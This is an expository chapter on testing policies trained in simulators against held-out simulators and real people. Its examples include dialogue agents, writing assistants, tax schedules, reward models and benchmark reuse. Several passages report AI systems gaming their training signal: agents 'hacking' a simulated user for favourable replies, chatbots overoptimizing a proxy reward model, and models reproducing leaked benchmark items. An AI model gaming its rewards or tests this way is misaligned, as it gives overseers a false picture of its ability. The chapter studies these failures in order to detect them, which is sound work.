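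They fitted three models of callers to 697 recordings of people using four handcrafted booking systems:

- The bigram model looks only at the system's last action and replies as often as callers in the recordings did.
- The Levin model allows only plausible pairs of prompt and reply.
- The Pietquin model extends the Levin model with a goal, a simple memory and a level of satisfaction.

Each model served to train one strategy. The score gives 25 points for each item the system learns and 25 more once it has confirmed the item, minus 1 point per system action. The strategy from the bigram model scored 129.9 on that model, 20% more than the best handcrafted system's 108.2. On the Pietquin model, it scored only 62.9. (The handcrafted systems earned their scores with real callers, so some of the 20% may exist only because simulated callers were easier to handle.)

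Schatzmann and colleagues traced the collapse to implicit confirmations. In many states, the bigram strategy mentions what it has understood without asking a question. Callers in the recordings replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, and the bigram model cannot learn that a confirmation on its own often gets no reply, so its simulated callers keep answering. Simulated callers in the other two models are much less likely to respond, especially if the system has understood them correctly. With these callers, the strategy can repeat "London" for several turns without getting a reply, losing points each time.

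In the reverse test, all three strategies scored about the same on the bigram model. Schatzmann and colleagues take this as a sign that strategies learned from a good model also work on a poor one. The similar scores also mean that the bigram model is no use as a held-out simulator here, because it doesn't separate good strategies from bad ones.

All three strategies also shared a flaw that the cross-tests did not reveal. Each opened by asking for all four items at once. Averaged over the possible states of a booking, the learned strategies asked for more than 90% of the missing items, compared with 24% to 43% for the handcrafted systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expect that with real callers such questions would cause more recognition errors, misunderstandings and hang-ups, but none of the three models penalized them. The models differ in theory, but they all learned from the same recordings,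 in which the systems asked for far less at a time.

Schatzmann and colleagues had no new callers, so they checked the strategies against the recordings. For each call, they measured how closely the system's actions matched the ones a learned strategy would have chosen, then correlated this match with the call's score. Over 643 calls, the correlation was highest for the Pietquin strategy, at 0.28, followed by the Levin strategy at 0.21 and the bigram strategy, again last, at 0.16. The researchers call 0.16 statistically insignificant, but their threshold of 0.195 fits a sample of about 100. For 643 independent calls the threshold would be about 0.08, though these calls weren't fully independent, since only 97 people made the original recordings. Even the highest correlation is weak. The check also provides little evidence about asking for four items at once, because the recorded systems didn't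 work that way.

### A harsher simulated user is not always a better test

One possible response to the failure on the Pietquin model is to hold out the most difficult simulated user available. Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, trained strategies on two kinds of simulated user and two levels of speech-recognition noise. The cooperative user replies with frequencies taken from real calls. The uncooperative user picks any reply with equal probability, so it is as likely to stay silent as to answer. The table gives average rewards.

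| Tested on | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.7 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.6 | 50.1 | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.7 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 10.0 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

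Training with high noise helped in almost every condition, including tests with low noise, but training with the uncooperative user did not. Lemon and Liu write that strategies trained on uncooperative users do well with cooperative ones but not the reverse. Their table doesn't support this. The strategies trained on uncooperative users lost about 20 points with cooperative users at low noise and at least 24 at high noise. The strategy trained on cooperative users with high noise lost less than 12 points with uncooperative users at low noise, and scored highest with them at high noise.

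Lemon and Liu did not intend the uncooperative user to be realistic. A strategy that fails with it may still work well with people, who seldom answer at random. The Pietquin model was a useful test because its simulated callers ignored prompts that real callers also tend to ignore.

Neither cross-test included new calls with people. But Lemon and Liu cite a 2006 trial in which a strategy learned from recorded dialogues performed well with real users, so learned strategies can transfer.

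### Writing assistants tried on simulated users and on people

In May 2026, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, reported both a cross-test and a trial with people. They took a small language model and trained a separate copy of it with each of four simulated users:

- **Plain role-play:** a chat model with instructions to act as a person who has a certain aim, such as making a text more concise.
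- **Role-play with a real opening:** the same, except that the first message comes from a real conversation.
- **Role-play with personas:** the instructions also describe a manner, such as impatience.
- **Fine-tuned user:** a model trained to predict what people typed in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

Each simulated conversation had at most five exchanges. Two language models scored it, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. The four copies of the assistant differed only in the simulated user they were trained with.

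The held-out user simulator was a second fine-tuned model, trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different chatbots. The table gives the judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Their 95% intervals are at most ±0.4 points.

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on plain role-play | Trained with a real opening | Trained with personas | Trained on fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
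| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants score almost the same on plain role-play, just as the three booking strategies did on the bigram model, but their scores differ more with the held-out user. With that user, training on plain role-play raises the assistant's score from 61.1 to 73.0, a retained gain of (73.0 − 61.1)/(82.8 − 61.1) = 0.55. This assistant would easily have passed a test that checked only whether it beat the untrained one.

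Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one. The conversation then continued from that reply. The trial included the untrained assistant, the one trained on plain role-play and the one trained on the fine-tuned user.

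| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned user against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned user against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The held-out simulator ranked the right assistant first. On that simulator, the assistant trained on plain role-play achieved over half of the winner's gain, but with people it achieved almost none. If gains with people are measured as percentage points of win rate above 50%, the ratio is 0.6/8.1 = 0.07. This comparison is rough because the two scales differ, and sampling error alone could raise the ratio to about 0.6. But the last row of the table also suggests that training on plain role-play achieved very little, since the winner beat that assistant by nearly the same margin as it beat the untrained one.

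The assistant gained 20.0 points on its own simulated user and 11.9 on the held-out one, about 60% as much. If the true gain was close to zero, as the results with people suggest, correlated errors could explain the false gain on the held-out simulator. On average, the held-out gain would be 60% as large if the two simulators' errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.6.

### Why the held-out score was too generous

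Some of the false gain may come from the judges rather than the simulated users. The scores in the cross-evaluation table are the same reward the assistants were trained to raise. An assistant that learned to write what the judges score highly will keep that advantage whichever simulated user it talks to. Two simulators can therefore share an error through their scoring even if their simulated users have nothing in common.

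Suh and colleagues took this risk into account in another test, WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations that the public WildChat data leaves out. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three language models that were not used in training check it against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements, the one trained on plain role-play met 53.6%, and the one trained on the fine-tuned user met 61.5%. The gain from plain role-play was 0.24 times the gain from the fine-tuned user, which is closer to the result with people than the held-out simulator's ratio of 0.55. WildBench also differs from the simulated conversations in its tasks and format, so the change of judges may account for only part of the difference between the two ratios.

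The held-out simulated user and WildBench ranked all five assistants in the same order. People compared only three of the five and could not tell two of those apart. A random ordering of three assistants would be right one time in six, so the agreement with people is modest evidence. Suh and colleagues propose testing across simulators as a practical proxy for tests with people. Their results support using it to choose between assistants, but not to estimate how much an assistant has improved.

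With the first fine-tuned simulated user, the winner's lead over the assistant trained with a real opening widened as the conversation went on, but with role-play users it stayed roughly flat. In the trial with people, the winner's share of the votes also tended to rise in later turns, as the result with the fine-tuned user had suggested.

### How independent the held-out user was

The held-out simulated user was much closer to one of the training simulators than to the other three. Suh and colleagues used the same method to make both of these fine-tuned users. They filtered WildChat conversations in nearly the same way, had a language model summarize what each person wanted, and trained a model to predict the person's messages. The winning assistant scored 82.5 on the first fine-tuned user and 82.8 on the second, as one would expect from two near-copies. The other assistants had not been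 trained with a simulated user of this kind.

This head start could have put the winner first in the held-out row even if it had been no better with people. Its results on the role-play users are more convincing, because it never trained on them and still scored at least as well on each one as the assistant that did. The trial with people, which used no simulated users, then confirmed the ranking.

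The four training simulators also shared a base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so any of its tendencies that survived fine-tuning could appear in all of them. Someone checking the simulators' origins would therefore have rated this hold-out as fairly weak for the winner and stronger for the assistants trained on role-play. Even the stronger hold-out showed an improvement that people did not notice.

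Using a more capable chat model for the role-play would probably not have fixed this, since a model that writes more fluently doesn't necessarily behave more like an ordinary user. When Suh and colleagues replaced the role-play model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants did not do significantly better on WildBench. Enlarging the fine-tuned user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help, and the assistant trained on the larger version beat the original winner in 56.8% of comparisons.

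### Agents tested only on other simulated users

Other researchers have run held-out tests on dialogue agents without a final trial on people. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.1 for a very predictable customer and to 1.0 for a much more varied one.

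The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training and reached them sooner. Zeng and colleagues also tracked both agents' scores during training on τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench, with either DeepSeek or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 playing the customer. With DeepSeek, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained on varied customers held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the first.

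A simple mismatch between the two language models is unlikely to explain the decline, because the second agent had also trained only on DeepSeek customers. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to "user-simulator hacking", in which the agent learns phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model. More tests with DeepSeek customers would not have revealed this. But the results don't show how either agent would do with real customers. Leading language models are all easier customers than people, so an agent that does well with both DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 may still rely on its customers being easy.

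Phan and colleagues used a wider range of held-out customers and users. They trained one agent on users simulated by GPT-5.5 and another on MIMESIS-9B, their own simulated user. MIMESIS-9B was trained on human conversations and on people's notes about why they had written each message. They then tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulated users that had not been used to train either agent. Five were general-purpose language models, and four were models other teams had built to imitate people.

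| Simulated user in the test | Agent trained on GPT-5.5 | Agent trained on MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | 30.7 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Mean | 26.1 | 29.5 |

The agent trained on MIMESIS won all nine comparisons. Shared origins between the training and test simulators don't seem to explain this. The agent had one of its largest leads with GPT-5.6 as the simulated user, even though GPT-5.6 is the successor to the model used to train the other agent. MIMESIS was trained on the same simulation tasks as Osim-8B, but the agent's lead with Osim-8B was close to its average. A third agent, which also learned from a coaching model's notes on the simulated user's private thoughts,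 raised the mean to 31.1.

The nine results count as fewer than nine independent tests, because language models share many errors. All three agents had been trained, so the scores show which training worked better but not how much any of it helped. Phan and colleagues tested the finished agents only on simulated users, but their ranking agrees with the one people gave Suh and colleagues' assistants. In both studies, training on a simulated user fitted to human conversations beat training on an ordinary chat model.

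### A learned tax schedule with paid players

A game with paid players is the nearest practical substitute for trying out a tax reform. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested a tax schedule from an early version of the AI Economist on Americans recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In groups of four, players controlled workers on the same map as in the simulation. They played for five minutes at a time and were paid $5 plus up to $10 more, depending on their utility. The game had four versions: no taxes, federal rates, the Saez formula and the learned schedule.

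The game differed from the simulation in several ways. Zheng and colleagues switched off trading because they found no interface that people could use well. Gathering materials no longer required labour, and building a house required 50% more. People produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers had to cut the income limits of all tax brackets to a third of their original values. Participants also fenced rivals off from resources or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

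In the first batch of games, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on the product of equality and productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch, it beat all three alternatives on a different measure that gives more weight to the utility of people with fewer coins.

These results don't test the largest gain from the simulation, in which the AI Economist beat the Saez formula by 16% using a planner that set new rates in every tax period. The participants faced a single fixed schedule, which had been only competitive with the Saez formula in simulation. The training simulator had therefore predicted a rough tie, and the first batch produced one. This is weak evidence of transfer, because scores varied so much between groups that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

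How Zheng and colleagues excluded games and chose the tax schedule adds some doubt. They excluded 14 of the 125 games because the players produced fewer than 1,000 coins in total, which they took as a sign of connection problems or poor participation. Since production is part of the score, this may also have removed games in which a tax discouraged work. They had picked the schedule from several learned policies that matched or beat the baselines, and they note that planners that behaved more randomly transferred less well. If they learned this from earlier games with people, the final trial was not a completely fresh test.

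Nobody tested the policies on a held-out simulator before the trial. Zhao and colleagues ran tests on taxpayers with different risk aversion three years later, but they used other policies, so we cannot tell from the two sets of results whether held-out tests predict trial results.

### Redistribution rules that people voted on

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained redistribution rules on simulated players and then had real players vote on them. The rules were for a four-player investment game. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. One player starts each round with 10 coins, and the other three each start with the same amount, between 2 and 10.

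They first trained neural networks to imitate how some 4,000 people played. An optimizer then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. New groups of people played one game under the learned rule and one under a rival rule, then voted on which rule to use in another game, played for money.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share of the fund | 66.2% |
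| Each player gets back their own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Players are paid according to the fraction of their coins they contributed | 54.5% |

The imitation players correctly predicted that the third rival would be the hardest to beat. But the learned rule's lead over that rival disappeared in the most unequal games, where the rule won only 47.4% of the votes, which could be due to chance.

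Koster and colleagues built a second simulator from a different theory. In each round, its players adjust their contributions in whatever direction would have raised their own payoff. A rule trained on these rational players paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who can outvote the richer one. When 736 people compared the two rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitation players. Under the rule trained on rational players, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less money.

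Before any of those people played, Koster and colleagues could have run a held-out test by scoring the rational players' rule on the imitation players, who had learned from data that included unequal games. If those players also stopped contributing when the rule paid them little, the test would have revealed the failure in advance. Instead, they tested the rules with people without this check. The result is still a useful benchmark, because researchers could now run a cross-test between the two simulators and compare it with a known vote.

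The rational players were also accurate when everyone started with the same number of coins. In that setting, the two rules worked almost identically and people had no clear preference between them, so a test limited to players with equal starting coins would have missed the problem.

Before training the rule, Koster and colleagues checked the imitation players against the choices of 384 new people, partly in games with starting amounts that were missing from the training data. They used the results to adjust the networks' settings. The check tested whether the simulated players behaved realistically under existing rules, not whether a new rule would exploit their remaining errors.

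### Sharing a common pool

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to a resource that can run out. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round, a rule allocates some of it to four players, who choose how much to keep and return the rest. The amount they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200 units. The optimizer searched for the rule that maximized the total the players kept.

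The simulated players had learned from several hundred games played under hand-written rules. Some of those rules divided the pool equally, some divided it in proportion to what each player had last returned, and others mixed the two. Unlike these, the learned rule is more generous when the pool is full, and it often cuts off players who return little, but only briefly.

Koster and colleagues tested the learned rule in an experiment with 160 groups of four people, 40 of which played under it. Those 40 groups kept about 150% more than the groups under the best hand-written rule and shared it more evenly, with a Gini index just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The results closely matched the predictions made with simulated players for total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted.

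The match is good evidence that these simulated players can predict responses to a rule unlike those in their data. However, the rule was trained on the same kind of simulated players that produced the predictions, so this was not a held-out test. Koster and colleagues suggest that the players could in theory be used to evaluate any new rule, but this experiment compares predictions with results for only four. They later wrote a simpler rule that imitates the learned one and tested it on the simulated players before giving it to people. With people, it performed about as well as the learned rule and was more popular.

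In simulation, games under the learned rule lasted 271 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 251. The first experiment stopped its games with people after 40 rounds, so it could not test whether cooperation would last as long as the simulation predicted.

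## Keeping the simulator held out, and where the parallel with test data fails

A run in a held-out simulator costs far less than a trial with people, so a team will be tempted to repeat it. Each run can reveal something about the simulator's errors. If that information influences the next policy, the simulator has become part of training, even if the optimizer never ran in it.

### How a simulator stops being held out

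A simulator most often stops being held out when the team retrains after a failure. Suppose a tax schedule tuned in Alder fails in Birch, the team changes a training setting, and the fifth version passes. If a policy with no real gain has a 10% chance of passing in Birch, the chance that at least one of five such policies passes is about 41% if their results are independent, and at most 50% even if they are not. These figures assume that the team learns only that each version failed. If it also sees the scores, it can choose changes that raise the score in Birch, and the 50% limit no longer holds.

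A team can also spoil the test without running it, by reading the simulator's code. Someone who knows that Birch lets top earners move income into companies but not abroad can design a tax schedule that closes only the first route. The schedule will then pass in Birch but may fail in the real world, where top earners can also move income abroad.

The third way is to submit several policies and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 20 policies each have a true gain of 3 points over the baseline. Birch's modelling error varies from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 2 points, and sampling error adds a standard deviation of 1 point. The two combine to √(4 + 1) = 2.24 points. The highest of 20 independent normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to gain

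3 + 1.87 × 2.24 = 7.2 points

although it is no better than the other 19. Running the winner again on fresh seeds removes the sampling error, but its average gain only drops to 6.3 points. The other 3.3 false points come from Birch's modelling error, which is the same on every seed. An unused simulator with unrelated errors would show a gain of 3 points on average.

Companies have made this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. That difference is within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only the higher score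 still moves up the ranking. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize.)

### Reusing test data safely

Machine-learning researchers have studied how much a test set can be reused before its results become unreliable. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Each example had 10,000 random attributes. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the holdout set was above 63%. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check individual attributes, but this still made it unreliable for testing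 the classifier.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, places a program between the analyst and the holdout data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program computes it on both the training and the holdout data.
3. If the two values are close, the program returns only the training value.
4. If they differ, it returns the holdout value with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
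5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst can ask a huge number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar scheme for a wider range of hypotheses, in which scientists explore one set of data and use a second set only to confirm a finding before publication.

Added noise protects a simulator less well than it protects data. The proof that noise protects data relies on independent examples, each with little influence on the result. In a simulator, a single behavioural rule can change every score, and a team can discover that rule from a few noisy answers.

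Another result by Dwork and colleagues carries over better to simulators because it makes no assumption about where the data come from. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, the team could have received at most 2^k different sets of answers. The risk that its next policy passes by mistake is then at most 2^k times the risk for a policy chosen without any answers. Three pass-or-fail answers allow at most eight possible sets, while three scores with 1,000 possible values each allow a billion. A tester can therefore protect a simulator by revealing less about each result, as well as by running fewer tests.

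*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies this idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its method releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's last released score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It rounds released scores to multiples of that margin. With a margin of 2 points, a policy team whose successive versions gained 4.1, 5.3, 5.8 and 6.9 would see 4, 4, 4 and 6, so it couldn't use the small rises in between to fit the simulator's quirks.

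Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an entrant who submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with n hidden labels, k such submissions create a false advantage that grows in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's worst error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n. But when they replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking, because the entrants had hardly overfitted. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) warns that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows with the number of accounts an entrant holds. A limit on tests should therefore apply to a whole team, including its partners.

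### What happened to heavily used test sets

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If the later models had won by fitting the old images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

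In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to how the new set was built. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of annotators who agreed with the label. They drew the new images from a pool that contained many poor ones, and with only a few annotators per image, some poor images got high agreement by luck. A new image was therefore usually a little worse than an old one with the same measured agreement. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

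Someone building a replacement simulator can make the same mistake. If the builder tries 200 settings and keeps the one that best matches a noisy survey, part of the match is luck. Scores in the old and new simulators may then differ in ways unrelated to the policy, which is another reason to compare gains over a baseline.

The ImageNet result is reassuring about reusing a test set to score models. Test sets have since begun to leak more directly, because language models learn from huge collections of text that can include the test questions and answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows that small models trained on public test sets can get strong leaderboard scores without generalizing.

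*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such leaks in four publicly available models. Given a few solved problems from the programming test HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other problems from the test with their reference solutions, reproducing 96% of the test this way. Its average score over 20 tests was the highest of the four models, but fell to the lowest when the researchers counted every leaked example as wrong. That rule is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway, but its original lead clearly can't be trusted.

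The same could happen to a published simulator. If its code is in the training data of a language model that designs tax policies, the simulator may no longer be held out, even if nobody on the team has read it. A tester who suspects this can change details of the simulator that shouldn't matter and see whether the policy still passes. The 2026 study did something similar with 89 programming tasks, slightly altering their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones.

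### What a million episodes can and cannot show

Test data have one advantage that no amount of careful custody can give a simulator. If test examples are independent draws from the cases of interest, a larger test set reduces the error at a known rate. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound states that the average over n examples satisfies

P(|average − true value| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 examples, the average is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time. With a million, the margin is 0.14 points. Testing 20 classifiers chosen in advance multiplies the right-hand side by 20, but widens the margin for 10,000 examples only from 1.4 to 1.8 points.

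The bound also holds for episodes in a held-out simulator, but there the "true value" is the simulator's long-run average, which includes its modelling error. Running a million more conversations with the simulated customers that Phan and colleagues tested would give a more precise estimate of the agent's success rate with those customers, but it wouldn't reduce the error of about 20 points.

Test data can suffer from a milder form of this problem. Recht and colleagues divide a change in accuracy into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, random sampling error, and a difference between the old and new distributions. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop. No formula limits the difference between distributions, so they had to build a new test set to measure it. For ImageNet, that difference was between two sets of photographs collected by nearly the same procedure,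 whereas for a tax simulator it is between simulated and real taxpayers. Nobody can sample taxpayers living under a tax that doesn't exist yet.

### Unseen domains and leave-one-out tests

One possible answer is to treat whole simulators as the test examples. This works well when a program generates them by drawing parameters from a known range. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for six control tasks, including balancing a pole, by varying properties such as mass and friction. With one common learning method, controllers succeeded 78% of the time when training and testing used the same fixed values, 71% when both used random values from the same range, and 48% on average in conditions that training had not covered. For a one-legged robot, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

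Hoeffding's bound applies to the middle case, with n as the number of random draws, because training and test conditions come from the same range. It doesn't apply to the last case, though even there the tests varied only the numbers in the equations.

Using such tests to predict real performance also requires assuming that the real world is one of the domains the program could have drawn. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) state this assumption in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*. They trained 60 policies for a robot arm that picks up a cube, and ranked them by their success in simulated scenes with new textures and lighting. They also fed 100 real camera images to each policy's network and measured how unusual its internal responses were compared with those in training. Combining the two scores brought the ranking closer to the real-world ranking in 87% of comparisons.

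A tax team could use this check by feeding real household records to its policy and seeing whether they fall outside the range the policy was trained on. But the records come from people living under the existing tax, so the check can show that the simulated population looks wrong today but can't show how real people will respond to the reform.

Independently built simulators don't come from a known range, and there are few of them. In a leave-one-out design with five simulators, a team trains a policy on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each simulator has been left out once. This produces five policies, so it tests the training method rather than any single policy. The five results are also related, because any two of the policies share three training simulators. If the team then trains a final policy on all five, no simulator is left to test it.

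Even five genuine held-out tests of one frozen policy are weak evidence of how it will do in a sixth simulator. If the policy gains 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 points, and we generously assume that the simulators are random draws from a population in which gains are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for the sixth gain runs from about −3 to 15 points. Without assuming normality, the sixth gain still has a one-in-six chance of being the lowest. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 tested simulators. Hoeffding's bound on the error, which was 1.4 points with 10,000 examples, is 61 points with five simulators.

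Correlated errors weaken the evidence further, since five simulators may provide only as much as two independent ones would. The real world also can't be treated as a sixth draw from the population of simulators that economists happen to build.

### Gold reward models

Researchers who train chatbots use a test that resembles a held-out simulator. They first train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimize the chatbot to raise its predicted score. The optimizer can exploit the reward model's errors just as it exploits a simulator's. Checking every step with people would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against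 the proxy's score alone, while also tracking the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. In one method, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. For this method the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimization has moved the chatbot's behaviour from its starting point (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

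They also show that if the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall. Since the gold score does fall, the errors must get worse for the unusual answers that heavy optimization finds. A tester who assumes normal errors may therefore underestimate how much of a heavily optimized policy's gain is false.

A tester can use the same method by saving the policy at several points in training and scoring each version in the held-out simulator. If the held-out score falls while the training score rises, this suggests that the policy was exploiting the training simulator in the later part of training. But if the team adopts the version with the highest held-out score, it needs another simulator for the final test.

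Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on how far the chatbot may move, again measured by KL divergence. Going from 1,000 to a million comparisons doubles log M and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks doing harm. They also cite work from 2023 to 2025 on methods that can limit the damage, such as combining several reward models or scoring pessimistically. The formula hasn't been tested on economic simulators, but it suggests that a simulator fitted to little data can't support a very long search.

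Unlike a held-out simulator, a gold model generates the experiment's labels, so it is right by definition within the experiment, and a fall in the score it gives proves that the optimizer went too far. A fall in Birch's score may instead come from an error in Birch. The gold experiments also can't show how far the gold model is from real people, which is the gap that matters most to a government.

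### Training on every simulator instead

A team with several simulators could also give up the held-out test and train on all of them. A policy that has to work in all of them can't rely on an error that only one contains. The best evidence for this comes from Lei and colleagues, who trained humanoid robot policies in one or more physics engines and tested them in an engine left out of training.

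| Engine left out | Best success rate after training in one other engine | Success rate after training in several others |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 14% | 40% (two engines) |
| IsaacSim | 72% | 83% (two engines) |
| MuJoCo | 50% | About 56% (three engines) |

Training in several engines helped in each row, but the size of the gain could not have been predicted from the other rows. The gain also depended on which engines were used. Policies trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded only 10% of the time in MuJoCo, slightly less often than those trained in Genesis alone. Training in the engines one after another worked much less well than training in them all at once, and sometimes made the policy worse in engines it had already trained in. A team that responds to a failure by retraining only in the held-out simulator may therefore undo some of the policy's earlier learning, and can no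 longer use that simulator as a held-out test.

Lei and colleagues offer a proof that a mixture of simulators is closer to reality than any single one. The proof assumes that reality lies closer to some mixture than to any individual simulator, and that the team has found the right weights. The first assumption is plausible if one simulator has too much friction and another too little, but it fails if all the simulators leave out the same thing.

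In one study, policies trained in several engines worked on a real robot without further training, but the study describes no comparable trial of policies trained in a single engine. In economics, interest-rate rules tuned to the average of several models usually did better across those models than rules tuned to one, but their advantage shrank in models left out of the tuning.

Whether to hold out a simulator depends on whether the team can test the policy on people before deploying it. If a trial would be cheap and safe, as it can be for a chatbot, it makes sense to train on every simulator and use the trial as the test. A tax reform usually takes effect across the whole country without a trial, so the team should hold out at least one simulator. With only two simulators, this means training on just one. That is still the better choice for a policy that would be hard to reverse, because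 training on both would leave no way to detect errors in them that the policy had learned to exploit.

### Rules for keeping the simulator

The keeper of a held-out simulator should have no stake in the policy. If a finance ministry tunes a tax schedule, a statistics office could keep the simulator and run the tests. The team tuning the policy still needs to build an adapter, so the keeper gives it a description of the simulator's inputs and outputs, along with a dummy program that returns meaningless numbers in the right format. The team can then find technical faults without seeing any real scores.

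Three tests per team is a reasonable limit. Singh and colleagues suggest the same limit on how many variants a company may test on Chatbot Arena at one time. If a useless policy has a 10% chance of passing each test, three tests raise the risk of a false pass to as much as 30%. To hold the total at 10%, the keeper should set the pass mark so that a useless policy has at most a 3.3% chance of passing each test. Tests that the team abandons or regrets also count toward the three.

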